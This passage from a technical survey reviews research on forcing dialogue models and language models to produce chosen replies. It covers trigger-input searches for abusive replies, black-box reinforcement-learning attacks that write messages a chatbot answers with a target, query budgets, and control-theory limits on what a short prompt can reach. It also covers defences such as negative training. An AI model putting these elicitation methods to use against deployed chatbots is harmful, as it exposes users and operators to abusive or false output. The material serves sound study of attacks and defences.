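In another respect, the hit criterion understates the danger, because it counts only one exact sentence when thousands of others would upset a user just as much. The probability of an abusive reply is the sum of the probabilities of all these sentences, which could be large even if each one is tiny. Angell and colleagues measured this kind of total for harmful requests, using a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful. They put 313 such requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models that developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B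 answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding. After 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The gap between greedy decoding and sampling that He and Glass found in 2018 also exists in much larger models with safety training.

### Why a support bot would threaten to kill someone

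He and Glass traced one target response, "I will kill you", to the training data. The word "kill" is common in Ubuntu support chat because stopping a running program is called killing a process. "Kill you" also appears in jokes, such as a warning that your mother might kill you if you wipe her copy of Windows 7. These uses make "I will kill you" a natural sentence for the model to build, and some of the inputs they found that trigger it were questions about killing processes.

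More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that passed the every-word test with plausible inputs appeared nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence, so the model was not just repeating that data. Because it had generalised well, He and Glass blame the training, which raises the probability of the replies in the data but does not penalise a fluent threat more than any other fluent sentence.

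This explanation fits "kill" on Ubuntu very well, but uncommon abusive words are harder to elicit. When He and Glass plotted the probability of each word in a sample of malicious targets, these words usually had low probabilities, which kept many targets from passing the every-word test. A model learns to avoid words that hardly ever occur in its training data, so the risk comes mainly from abuse that uses everyday words.

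### Teaching the model what not to say

If the missing lesson is the cause, then supplying it should help. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tested this by training models on their own bad replies. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if reply *y* to input *x* is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the expected number of unacceptable replies, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ has a simple form:

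$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

To reduce the risk, then, the trainer lowers the log-likelihood of each bad reply that the model produces. Waiting for the model to produce one could take hundreds of millions of samples, so He and Glass departed from the formula and supplied the bad replies themselves. For each target on a list, they ran gibbs-enum to find a trigger input *x*\*. If the pair counted as a hit, they took a small step to make the target less probable, followed by a step to make an ordinary reply from the training data more probable:

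$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^{*}\mid x^{*})$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\lambda_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_{\mathrm{pos}}\mid x_{\mathrm{pos}})$$

They repeated the two steps until the pair was no longer a hit, then moved to the next target. The step size α was 0.01, and the weight λ on ordinary replies was 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other collections. They went through the list 20 times and searched for new trigger inputs each time, because other inputs may still work after one stops working.

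He and Glass trained on 500 malicious targets and tested on 500 others. They also tried expanding the training list to 2,500 with machine-made paraphrases. The table shows hit rates with any input allowed, using the every-word test for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and the average test for Switchboard. Perplexity, where lower is better, shows how much the training worsened the models' performance on ordinary conversation.

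| Data | Measure | Before | After, 500 targets | After, 2,500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | hits, trained targets | 16.4% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Ubuntu | hits, new targets | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Ubuntu | perplexity | 59.49 | 60.42 | 62.11 |
| Switchboard | hits, trained targets | 27.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Switchboard | hits, new targets | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Switchboard | perplexity | 42.81 | 42.91 | 43.51 |
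| OpenSubtitles | hits, trained targets | 40.7% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| OpenSubtitles | hits, new targets | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |
| OpenSubtitles | perplexity | 70.81 | 77.90 | 74.07 |

Hit rates fell sharply everywhere, which supports the diagnosis. The improvement on new targets is less impressive because many of them closely resemble the trained ones. For example, "you are stupid" was on the training list and "you are so stupid" was on the test list. He and Glass also used a weaker search than in 2018, with five sweeps and five restarts, and they note that a longer search finds slightly more hits. The comparison of before and after is still fair, but trigger inputs may remain even where the hit rate is zero.

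The training mostly did little harm to ordinary conversation. Perplexity rose by 4.4% on Ubuntu and 1.6% on Switchboard with the longer list of targets. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with 500 targets but fell slightly below its starting value with 1,000, so some of the change is probably noise. On ordinary messages, the ten most probable replies before and after training overlapped by more than 90%. He and Glass also had people compare replies and found no loss of quality, but those replies came from a separate experiment that used negative training to stop models repeating "I don't know".

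At first, the training also lowered the probability of ordinary words that are common in insults, such as "you" and "are", sometimes so far that the model gave them low probabilities in normal conversation. He and Glass therefore exempted six common words and the end marker from the negative step, so that "I hate you" lowered only the probability of "hate". This helped, but they found that almost every word in the malicious sentences still lost probability. In "I shall take my revenge", they would have preferred to penalise only "take my revenge". They left open whether the method can truly teach a model manners.

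Later work explains why the step towards ordinary replies is necessary. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on making models forget chosen training material, tests the negative step alone and reports a "catastrophic collapse", in which the model quickly becomes useless for everything. This happens because the push on a word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability, so the push stays near full strength long after the word has become improbable. He and Glass's procedure limits the damage by stopping once a target is no longer a hit.

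Developers of large language models now commonly use reinforcement learning, which samples replies, scores them, and makes high-scoring ones more probable. It directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model samples one, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce low-scoring replies and then make those replies less probable in the main model. They start from a given prompt and look for bad replies, whereas He and Glass start from a given bad reply and look for prompts. In a small test with one prompt and two-token replies, where they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly, their method reduced that probability much more than standard training did, while the average score stayed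 nearly the same.

All these methods train on bad replies that people or searches have already found. Whether other replies improve too depends on how well the training generalises, and He and Glass's two lists are a weak test of that because their insults are nearly identical. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves a related limit for large language models that developers train to refuse adversarial prompts. Such training can make a model very likely to refuse from the first word, but it need not change the chance that the model refuses after starting a reply with a compliant phrase that never came up in training.

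## Learning to run a chatbot backwards from its replies alone: the 2019 and 2020 studies

He and Glass could follow gradients because they had trained the models they attacked. Someone using a public chatbot usually has black-box access, meaning they can only send messages and read the replies. In 2019 Liu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Michigan State University, asked whether that is enough to find trigger inputs. They trained a second network to run the chatbot backwards, by taking a target response and writing a message that should produce it. *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, describes a different method that starts a new search for every target.

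The chatbot in the first study was a seq2seq model from ParlAI, a public research platform for dialogue systems. It was trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, each with one message and one reply. The researchers could have looked at its parameters but chose not to, so that the test would resemble an attack on somebody else's service. The 2020 study almost certainly used the same model, since it reported the same design and identical scores for replies to ordinary messages. Like He and Glass's models, it had no system prompt and no memory of earlier messages, so the attacker controlled the whole input.

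### A network that writes the message

Liu and colleagues first collected 160,000 posts from Twitter, sent each one to the chatbot and recorded the reply. They then swapped the message and reply in each pair and trained a new seq2seq network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, to predict the message from the reply. For example, if the chatbot had answered "where were you" with "i was at work", the reverse network learned to produce "where were you" when given "i was at work".

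Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) had already swapped the pairs in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, training a reversed model to make chatbots less dull. Their system listed possible replies and favoured those from which the reversed model could best predict the message.

Swapped pairs show the network which messages tend to come before a reply, but a typical message isn't always the one that works. In a second stage, the network therefore wrote messages of its own and learned from the chatbot's replies to them. The score for a message *x* was the similarity between the chatbot's reply *D*(*x*) and the target *y*\*:

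$$R(x,y^{*})=\frac{\bar e_{D(x)}\cdot\bar e_{y^{*}}}{\lVert\bar e_{D(x)}\rVert\,\lVert\bar e_{y^{*}}\rVert}$$

Here *ē* is the average embedding of a sentence's words, excluding punctuation. The score is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To speed up training, the researchers counted every score below 0.5 as 0.

This is an amortised search, in which the attacker trains one network to write inputs for many target responses instead of searching afresh for each. The researchers chose it because separate searches would need very many interactions with the chatbot for each target, which they thought unrealistic for someone attacking a live service.

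### Learning from a score

With black-box access, there is no gradient showing how a different word would have changed the chatbot's reply, so the reverse network has to learn from the score alone. This can be done with REINFORCE, a method from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

Write π_θ(*x*|*y*\*) for the probability that the reverse network, with parameters θ, gives to the message *x* when it receives the target *y*\*. The aim is to maximise the average score of the messages it writes:

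$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x}\pi_\theta(x\mid y^{*})\,R(x,y^{*})$$

Changing θ changes the probabilities but not the scores, because the chatbot's reply to a given message stays the same. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so we can replace ∇π with π∇log π:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_x R\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\sum_x \pi_\theta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

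The last form is an average over messages that the network itself writes, so a sample of *N* messages gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(x_i,y^{*})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid y^{*})$$

The network generates *N* messages for a target, and the attacker sends them to the chatbot and scores the replies. Training then raises each message's probability in proportion to its score. Negative training, by He and Glass, uses the same identity, but it samples replies and aims to make the bad ones less likely.

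The formula that Liu and colleagues printed has an extra factor of π inside the average. This is a serious mistake, as a small example shows. Suppose the network can write only two messages. It gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and the reply to A scores 0.9 while the reply to B scores 0.6. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds of A, so that a higher θ makes A more probable. Then ∇log π is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, and the correct gradient is

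$$0.2\times0.9\times0.8-0.8\times0.6\times0.2=0.048$$

This is positive, so the network learns to write the better message more often. With the extra factor, the result is

$$0.2^2\times0.9\times0.8-0.8^2\times0.6\times0.2=-0.048$$

and the network learns to avoid the better message. The printed formula in effect maximises the sum of *R*π², which favours messages that are already probable. The slip was probably confined to the paper. Training did raise the scores, and in 2020 the group printed the same extra factor halfway through the derivation but a correct formula at the end.

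Even the correct estimate is noisy when *N* is small. In the example, whenever the network samples B, the update makes B more probable because B's score is positive. The network improves only because the samples of A outweigh this on average. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual remedy of subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because ∇log π averages to zero. With a baseline of 0.7, A's score becomes 0.2 and B's becomes −0.1, so sampling either one now makes A more probable. Counting low scores as zero also stops the worst messages from becoming more probable, but it changes the aim slightly, since a reply that scores 0.49 is then treated the same as complete nonsense.

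### What the reverse network achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the network on two lists of targets. The "generated" list contained replies that the chatbot had given to other tweets, so a trigger input certainly existed for each. The "real" list contained sentences that people had written on Twitter, which the chatbot might never say. Each list had 200 targets of one to three words, 200 of four to six, and 200 of seven to ten. Liu and colleagues warn about malicious statements, but they drew all the targets at random and so did not test how easily an attacker could get the chatbot to make such a statement.

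The network could write a single message by greedy decoding, or many by beam search, which extends several probable partial messages at once. With beam search, the researchers sent up to 200 finished messages to the chatbot and kept the one that got the best reply. Roughly 80% to 100% of targets on both lists then reached a similarity of 0.5. Among generated targets of four words or more, about 80% or more reached 0.7.

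The next table gives the average similarity for the real targets. The first row is for the original messages, which people had answered with the target sentences.

| Message sent to the chatbot | 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message from Twitter | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| Reverse network before reinforcement learning, one message | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Reverse network after reinforcement learning, one message | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
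| The same, best of 50 messages | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| The same, best of 200 messages | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |

Most of the gain came from having many tries. Reinforcement learning added only 0.03 to 0.04. Sending 50 messages instead of one added another 0.11 to 0.12, and going from 50 to 200 added about 0.02.

This makes the comparison with the first row unfair, because the original message got one try and the reverse network got 200. The best of 200 ordinary messages would also have scored well. Suppose, using invented figures, that replies to random tweets score 0.40 on average against a short target, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and a bell-shaped spread. The best of 200 would then score about 0.62, as high as the reverse network. The researchers did not run this test or try beam search on the network from before reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much either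 stage of training helped an attacker who would send 200 messages anyway.

Later work suggests that swapped pairs can be quite effective without reinforcement learning. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reversed a larger dialogue model, DialoGPT, using messages that had already drawn unsafe replies from three chatbots. Of the 42,906 new messages it generated, 22,069 drew unsafe replies from all three at least half the time. However, the study counted any unsafe reply, which is much easier to produce than a particular one.

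### A new search for each target

The 2020 method, the Target Dialogue Generation Policy Network (TDGPN), writes messages with an ordinary language model trained on 1.9 million tweets and replies. The model doesn't take the target as input, so the attacker trains a fresh copy for each target until it writes a message that makes the chatbot produce that target.

REINFORCE in its simplest form gives every word in a message the same credit. If a message scores 0.8, the update favours all its words equally, including any that made no difference. Liu and colleagues instead estimated a score for each partial message. They let the network complete the message in several ways, sent the completed versions to the chatbot and took the average:

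$$R(x_{1:t})=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_r}\mathrm{Sim}\big(y^{*},D(x^{(j)})\big)$$

Here *x*₁:ₜ is the first *t* words of the message, and *x*⁽ʲ⁾ is one of *N*ᵣ complete messages that begin with them. If messages that begin with "where" score 0.5 on average and those that begin with "where were" score 0.7, then "where" gets a credit of 0.5 and "were" gets 0.7.

For a target response, the search runs as follows:

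1. Look through a collection of 200,000 messages and the chatbot's replies to them, and take the five messages whose replies are most similar to the target. These form the first batch. In later rounds, the network writes five messages itself.
2. At each word of each message, let the network complete the message five times, send the results to the chatbot and average their scores.
3. Update the network by REINFORCE, giving each word its own score.
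4. Take the highest-scoring of all the completed messages, which the researchers call "pacesetters", and train the network once to imitate them.
5. Stop when a reply is similar enough to the target, or give up after 50 rounds.

The pacesetters help at the start of the search, when the untrained network writes almost nothing that earns a good score and REINFORCE has little to learn from. Imitating them lets the network make full use of the few messages that happen to score well.

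TDGPN did somewhat better than the reverse network on the real targets, with average similarities of 0.69, 0.726 and 0.748 for the three lengths. It beat the best earlier results by 0.07 for the shortest targets and 0.02 for the longest. With TDGPN, at least about 80% of generated targets with four or more words reached a similarity of 0.8, but only 34.5% of the shortest ones did.

Liu and colleagues also tried the looser task of getting a single chosen word into the reply. They took 200 targets at random from the 800 most frequent words in their Twitter collection and wrote a list of 50 malicious or dirty words that a chatbot should avoid. TDGPN succeeded for 65% of the common words, after 12.6 rounds on average, and for 30% of the malicious ones, after 38.7 rounds. The gap is larger than it looks, because the researchers allowed twice as many messages per round and twice as many rounds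 for the malicious words.

Forcing a chatbot to say a malicious word does not always produce abuse. The paper prints three successful replies for malicious words, and none of them insults the user. One calls a third person an idiot, and another uses a swear word for some food. A screenshot of a company's chatbot swearing could still embarrass the company, so the keyword test measures a real risk, but not the risk of the chatbot threatening or insulting the user.

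There is also a problem with the claim that this attack is black-box. For the word task, the score is

$$R(x)=\max_{t}\Big(P_t(w^{*})-\max_{w\ne w^{*}}P_t(w)\Big)$$

where *P*ₜ(*w*) is the probability that the chatbot gives to the word *w* at position *t* of its reply. The score is positive when the target word *w*\* is the most probable word at some position, which is when greedy decoding would produce it. But an attacker can't compute this from the reply, because it depends on the probabilities behind the reply.

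Those probabilities help greatly because they show which failed messages came close to working, which the text alone does not show. The researchers also subtracted each batch's average score as a baseline and replaced negative results with zero, so a near miss is still rewarded if it scores above the batch average. Because the attack uses the probabilities, the 65% and 30% figures apply to an attacker whose access lies between black-box and white-box, such as a customer of a service that returns token probabilities. In the experiments on whole responses, the score needs only the text of the reply, so those attacks are black-box.

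### What a similarity score measures

The main success rates depend on the threshold, and 0.5 is very low. Even without an attack, the chatbot's replies to the original messages scored 0.518 on average against targets of four to six words and 0.566 against longer ones. An 80% success rate at this threshold is therefore weak evidence that the attack works.

A separate group at McGill University had found similar values three years before the first attack. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) used the same measure to compare the replies of five ordinary dialogue systems on Twitter with the replies that people had actually given. The averages ranged from 0.483 to 0.599. Volunteers also rated how suitable each reply was, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measure on Twitter and no significant correlation on Ubuntu technical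 chats. Liu, Lowe and colleagues concluded that the measure mainly shows whether two replies are on the same topic. Their test is a little stricter than an attacker needs, because a reply can suit a conversation without meaning the same as the reply a person gave, while an attacker only needs to know whether the chatbot's reply means the same as the target.

The measure handles that badly too, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence without moving the average much. Suppose, for simplicity, that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding one new word to a sentence of *n* different words then gives a similarity of

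$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

For "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you", *n* is 4 and the similarity is 0.89. For a nine-word sentence, the similarity is 0.95. Real word vectors usually overlap, which tends to push the score higher. The score also stays high when a word is replaced with its opposite. *Social Emotion Mining Techniques for Facebook Posts Reaction Prediction* (2017) reports a similarity of 0.927 between "I really love your car" and "I really hate your car" using averaged word vectors. An error analysis in *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) includes both negation and opposites among the cases where such measures score too high.

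This fault appears in the attack results. The reply mentioned earlier that begins "i'm not" still scored 0.952. That may be less of a failure than it seems, since the message had said that the speaker ought to be nervous, and "i'm not" could be an answer to that. But the score doesn't depend on the message, so it would be the same either way. In 2020, a reply that only added an apology to its target also scored 0.952, while "nothing much, just chillin" scored 0.826 for a target that says much the same thing in cruder words. An attacker who cared about meaning would prefer that reply to several with higher scores.

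Averaging also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" matches "the man bit the dog" perfectly. A score of 1.0 therefore doesn't guarantee an exact match. Liu and colleagues write that He and Glass's search failed to produce exact targets, but it produced most of the ordinary targets word for word. Liu and colleagues don't say how many exact matches their own method produced, and the 2020 paper gives no count either.

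Longer targets were generally easier for TDGPN, and the formula suggests that this is partly an effect of the measure. One stray word lowers the score by 0.18 for a two-word target but by only 0.05 for a nine-word target. Scores for replies to the original messages also rise with target length, from 0.439 to 0.566, even though those messages weren't meant to produce the targets.

Replacing averaged word vectors with a modern sentence embedding would help with word order but not reliably with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested a range of recent embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. When people had rated a pair as nearly or fully equivalent, the models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in the pair in about 23% of cases, and this rose to 52% for pairs rated one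 step lower. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ by two words have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

These faults matter more in an attack than in ordinary evaluation, because the attack searches for high scores. If some replies score well without matching the target's meaning, a search through hundreds of messages will tend to find them. The remedy is to check the results with a judge that played no part in the search. Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, used human judges. They trained a search for messages that draw unsafe replies from BlenderBot, an openly available chatbot, using scores from an automatic classifier. The human judges confirmed the effect, with the share of replies they rated unsafe rising from 9.21% to as much as 26.32%. But the version of the search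 that scored highest with the classifier was different from the one that people found most effective.

The crafted messages have had less scrutiny than the replies. Both papers describe them as smooth and natural, unlike He and Glass's jumbles of words, and attribute this to the language modelling that the networks learned first. The printed examples broadly fit that description and read like hasty tweets, but neither paper measures this quality. Neither score rewards fluency, so a long search could drift away from normal language. Yu and Sagae guarded against this with a penalty for straying too far from what the chatbot would write.

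### Replies that suit every message

In both studies, the attacks did much better on sentences that the chatbot had produced before than on sentences written by people. The researchers attribute this to a well-known tendency of early dialogue models to give the same safe reply to almost everything. Li and colleagues trained a seq2seq model on 20 million pairs of film subtitles, and its top answer was "I don't know" when they asked what it was doing, its name and its age.

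The habit comes from how such models learn. Suppose that in the training data people answer "How old are you?" with fifty different ages, each just under 2% of the time, and with "I don't know" 3% of the time. Almost everyone gives an age, but "I don't know" is still the most common single reply. It also fits thousands of other questions, so it appears very often in the training data. Under greedy decoding, a huge number of messages therefore produce the same few replies, and many specific replies have no message that produces them.

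The replies that are easiest to force are the least useful to an attacker. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that "I don't know" can answer anything, which makes it hard to guess the original question. An attacker needs only one message that produces the reply, whether or not it is the original. Forcing a specific threat or a false statement about a named company is much harder, because there may be no message that makes the chatbot say it.

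This protection is a side effect of poor training, and operators have good reason to remove it. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, trained a chatbot on everyday dialogues and checked how often it rated "I don't know" above the true reply, even for messages it had trained on. It did so 71.5% of the time with standard settings, and less than 5% of the time after a thorough search for better ones. A chatbot that gives more varied and specific answers is more useful, but it probably also gives an attacker more replies to choose from.

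The same habit casts doubt on the good results for generated targets. Before each attack on a target response, TDGPN already had 200,000 messages with the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot gives a certain reply to one message in 50,000, the chance that this collection contains it at least once is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\Big)^{200{,}000}\approx 98\%$$

An attacker could look up such a target and send the message paired with it. The reverse network had a similar collection of 160,000 pairs. Neither paper reports how well looking up the nearest reply would have worked alone, though the first batch of every TDGPN search came from such a lookup. For generated targets, a lookup may have been enough for much of the success, without any training. The real targets are a better test of the methods, and the average similarity on them never rose above 0.75.

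### Counting the queries

Every score in these experiments requires a reply from the chatbot, and the operator of a live service could limit, charge for or notice these queries. Liu and colleagues stress that an attacker can't interact with someone else's system without limit. They describe the reverse network's training as offline and count only the 50 or 200 messages sent for each target after training.

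But training also requires querying the chatbot. Building the collection took 160,000 queries. The reinforcement learning then used all 160,000 replies as targets and sent at least one new message for each, bringing the total to at least 320,000 queries. The paper doesn't report the number of messages per target or the number of passes through the list. With five messages per target and ten passes, the total would be over eight million.

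TDGPN uses up to 12,500 queries to search for one target response (5 messages × 5 completions × 10 words × 50 rounds). The word task has messages of at most five words and does not use the collection of 200,000 pairs.

| Method | Queries before the first target | Queries per target |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse network (2019) | at least 320,000 | up to 200 |
| TDGPN (2020), target response | 200,000 | up to 12,500 |
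| TDGPN (2020), common word | none | up to 6,250 |
| TDGPN (2020), malicious word | none | up to 25,000 |

If an attacker wants only one particular reply, TDGPN needs fewer queries than the reverse network. If every TDGPN search runs to its limit, the reverse network needs fewer queries in total once there are more than about ten targets, assuming the minimum figure for training, or about 650 targets, assuming eight million training queries. He and Glass's search could use up to 750,000 runs of the model for a single target, but those ran on their own computers, where no chatbot operator could count them.

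At one message per second, 12,500 queries take about three and a half hours, and 320,000 take nearly four days. A determined person could send that many, particularly with several accounts, but an ordinary user sends far fewer. Both methods assume that the chatbot always gives the same reply to the same message. If it samples its replies, so that they vary, the attacker has to send each message several times to learn how well that message works.

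An attacker might avoid most of this cost by training on a downloaded model and then sending only the finished messages to the real service, but neither study tried that. Both attacked one small research model under conditions the researchers controlled, so Liu and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that they have shown everyday chatbots can be manipulated. In 2020 they were more careful about other kinds of chatbot, and left to future work attacks on rule-based systems and on systems that pick stored replies. They expected TDGPN to work on these too, but a stored collection limits the attacker to the replies already in it, and a system that does not compute word probabilities cannot supply the score used in the word task.

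## Which replies a short prompt can reach: the control-theory studies of 2023

The searches for trigger inputs from 2018 to 2020 often failed, which could mean either that the inputs were hard to find or that none existed. In 2023 several groups studied which inputs exist, a question that simple counting can partly answer. They used control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how far an outside signal can steer a system.

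### More replies than prompts

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and fix everything in its context except a two-token prompt. There are 3² = 9 possible prompts, and under greedy decoding each gives one reply. But there are 3³ = 27 replies of three tokens, so at least 18 of them have no prompt. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, prompts of exactly *k* tokens reach at most *V*ᵏ replies, so the share of all *m*-token replies that they can reach is at most

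$$\frac{V^{k}}{V^{m}}=V^{-(m-k)}$$

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, prompts of a given length can produce at most one in 30,000 of the replies that are one token longer. Allowing shorter prompts hardly changes this, because the longest prompts far outnumber all the others combined.

The bound is looser when replies are sampled, but it still holds. The probabilities of all the replies to one prompt add up to 1, so at most 1/*p* of those replies can have a probability of *p* or more. There are *V*ᵏ prompts of *k* tokens, so at most *V*ᵏ/*p* replies can reach that probability with at least one of them.

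Counting is much less informative about sensible replies. He and Glass's attention model for Ubuntu support chat had a perplexity of about 51, which suggests very roughly 51ᵐ likely replies of *m* tokens. Ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 30,000 outnumber the likely replies of any length up to 26 tokens, so counting can't show that any of those replies is out of reach. Counting also doesn't explain why He and Glass never forced a random string, since their inputs had 15 words and the strings had at most eight. A prompt longer than the reply can contain the reply and an instruction to repeat it.

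The true number of reachable replies is lower than the bound because many prompts produce the same reply. Finding out which replies are reachable takes experiments.

### Forcing the next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, gave the question a formal definition. Write *x*₀ for the text that the attacker can't change and *u* for the prompt. The reachable set is every output that some prompt of at most *k* tokens produces under greedy decoding:

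$$\mathcal{R}^{k}(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{the model outputs } y \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k\,\}$$

A model is *k*-ε controllable on a collection *D* of contexts and target outputs if the share of unreachable targets is at most ε:

$$\Pr_{(x_0,\,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\notin\mathcal{R}^{k}(x_0)\,\big]\le\varepsilon$$

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens reach 97 of 100 targets, the model is *k*-ε controllable on those targets with *k* = 10 and ε = 0.03.

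The researchers tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They put the prompt in front of the passage, and the target was always a single token. They first built prompts of one to three tokens by trying every token in the vocabulary, keeping the one that made the target most probable, and then trying every token in front of it. If this failed, they searched for prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens with GCG, the gradient-guided method mentioned earlier.

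They chose the targets in three ways: the token that came next in the article, each of the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probabilities, and tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

| Target token | Model | Pairs tested | Reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0% |
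| 75 most likely tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.4% |
| 75 most likely tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.5% |
| 75 most likely tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.7% |
| Random token | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4% |

The figures for the 75 most likely tokens are averages, so some of these tokens may have been much harder to reach than others. These 75 are also a very small part of Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The random targets give a better idea of how much an attacker can reach, and the search found a prompt for fewer than half of them.

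Among the random tokens that the search reached, there was almost no relationship between the length of the prompt and the token's original probability. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A word's low probability in normal use therefore gives an operator little reason to think that no short prompt can produce it.

All these figures are lower bounds, because a search can miss prompts that exist, as He and Glass's search did. In the tests on true next tokens, the share of failures fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the prompt, so longer prompts would probably have produced some of the next tokens that the tested prompts did not.

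A few tokens can be unreachable under greedy decoding, whatever the input. A model scores each token by multiplying its internal vector by a set of weights for that token. Suppose the vector were a single number *h* and three tokens had the weights −1, 0.5 and 1. If *h* is positive, the third token scores highest, and if *h* is negative, the first does, so greedy decoding never picks the second. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 150 public models. They found some in 13 translation models and none in the seven language models, and the affected tokens were mostly rare and meaningless. They didn't test Falcon, but given their results, unreachable tokens are unlikely to explain more than a small part of its failures.

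### How far this is from a chatbot

When the output is a single token, the number of possible prompts doesn't limit which outputs can be forced, because there are as many one-token prompts as possible outputs. Forcing a sentence is harder because the same prompt has to produce the right token at every step. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work. Their success rates can't be multiplied together to estimate the rate for a sentence, because the steps are not independent.

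The three models were also base models, trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. In 2024 other researchers forced LLaMA-2, a model with safety training, to output number sequences.

A chatbot user's message comes after the system prompt, but the experiment put the attacker's text before the fixed passage. Bhargava and colleagues chose this order partly because it suits the design of system prompts. Their results therefore apply more directly to an operator writing a system prompt than to a user trying to get around one. The fixed passages were also far shorter than a long system prompt.

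### A bound for one layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do, but only for a single self-attention layer. Self-attention is the step in which a large language model passes information between tokens. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens of both the prompt and the fixed text.

Suppose the attacker wants a certain output vector at position *i* of the fixed text. The fixed text pushes the output partly in other directions, at right angles to the target, and the prompt has to cancel that push exactly. Let *d*ᵢ be the size of the push when there is no prompt. No prompt of *k* tokens can produce the target if

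$$d_i>k\,\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{A\,\sigma\,M}{g_i}$$

*M* is the largest size of the prompt's token vectors, σ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and *A* is the largest raw attention weight that a prompt token can receive. *g*ᵢ is the sum of the raw weights that the fixed text gives to its own tokens. If *d*ᵢ is 1.5 and γᵢ is 0.2, the theorem rules out prompts of up to seven tokens. It doesn't rule out eight, but eight may still not be enough.

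Since *g*ᵢ has one term for each fixed token, it grows as the fixed text gets longer. A larger *g*ᵢ lowers the threshold and so rules out more targets. Other things being equal, a longer fixed text therefore makes exact steering harder. Bhargava and colleagues write that a larger *g*ᵢ may make targets easier to reach, but their formula implies the opposite.

The theorem leaves most of the practical question open. A real model has many layers, with other computations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues describe analysing the whole stack as an open problem. The theorem also concerns exact vectors at every position of the fixed text, while an attacker only needs the final vector to favour the right token. The 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* presents the prompts that searches find as a lower bound on the reachable set and the theorem as an upper bound for self-attention.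 But the lower bound applies to the tokens that a whole model outputs and the upper bound to the vectors inside one layer, so they don't bound the same set.

### Every vector, but not every sentence

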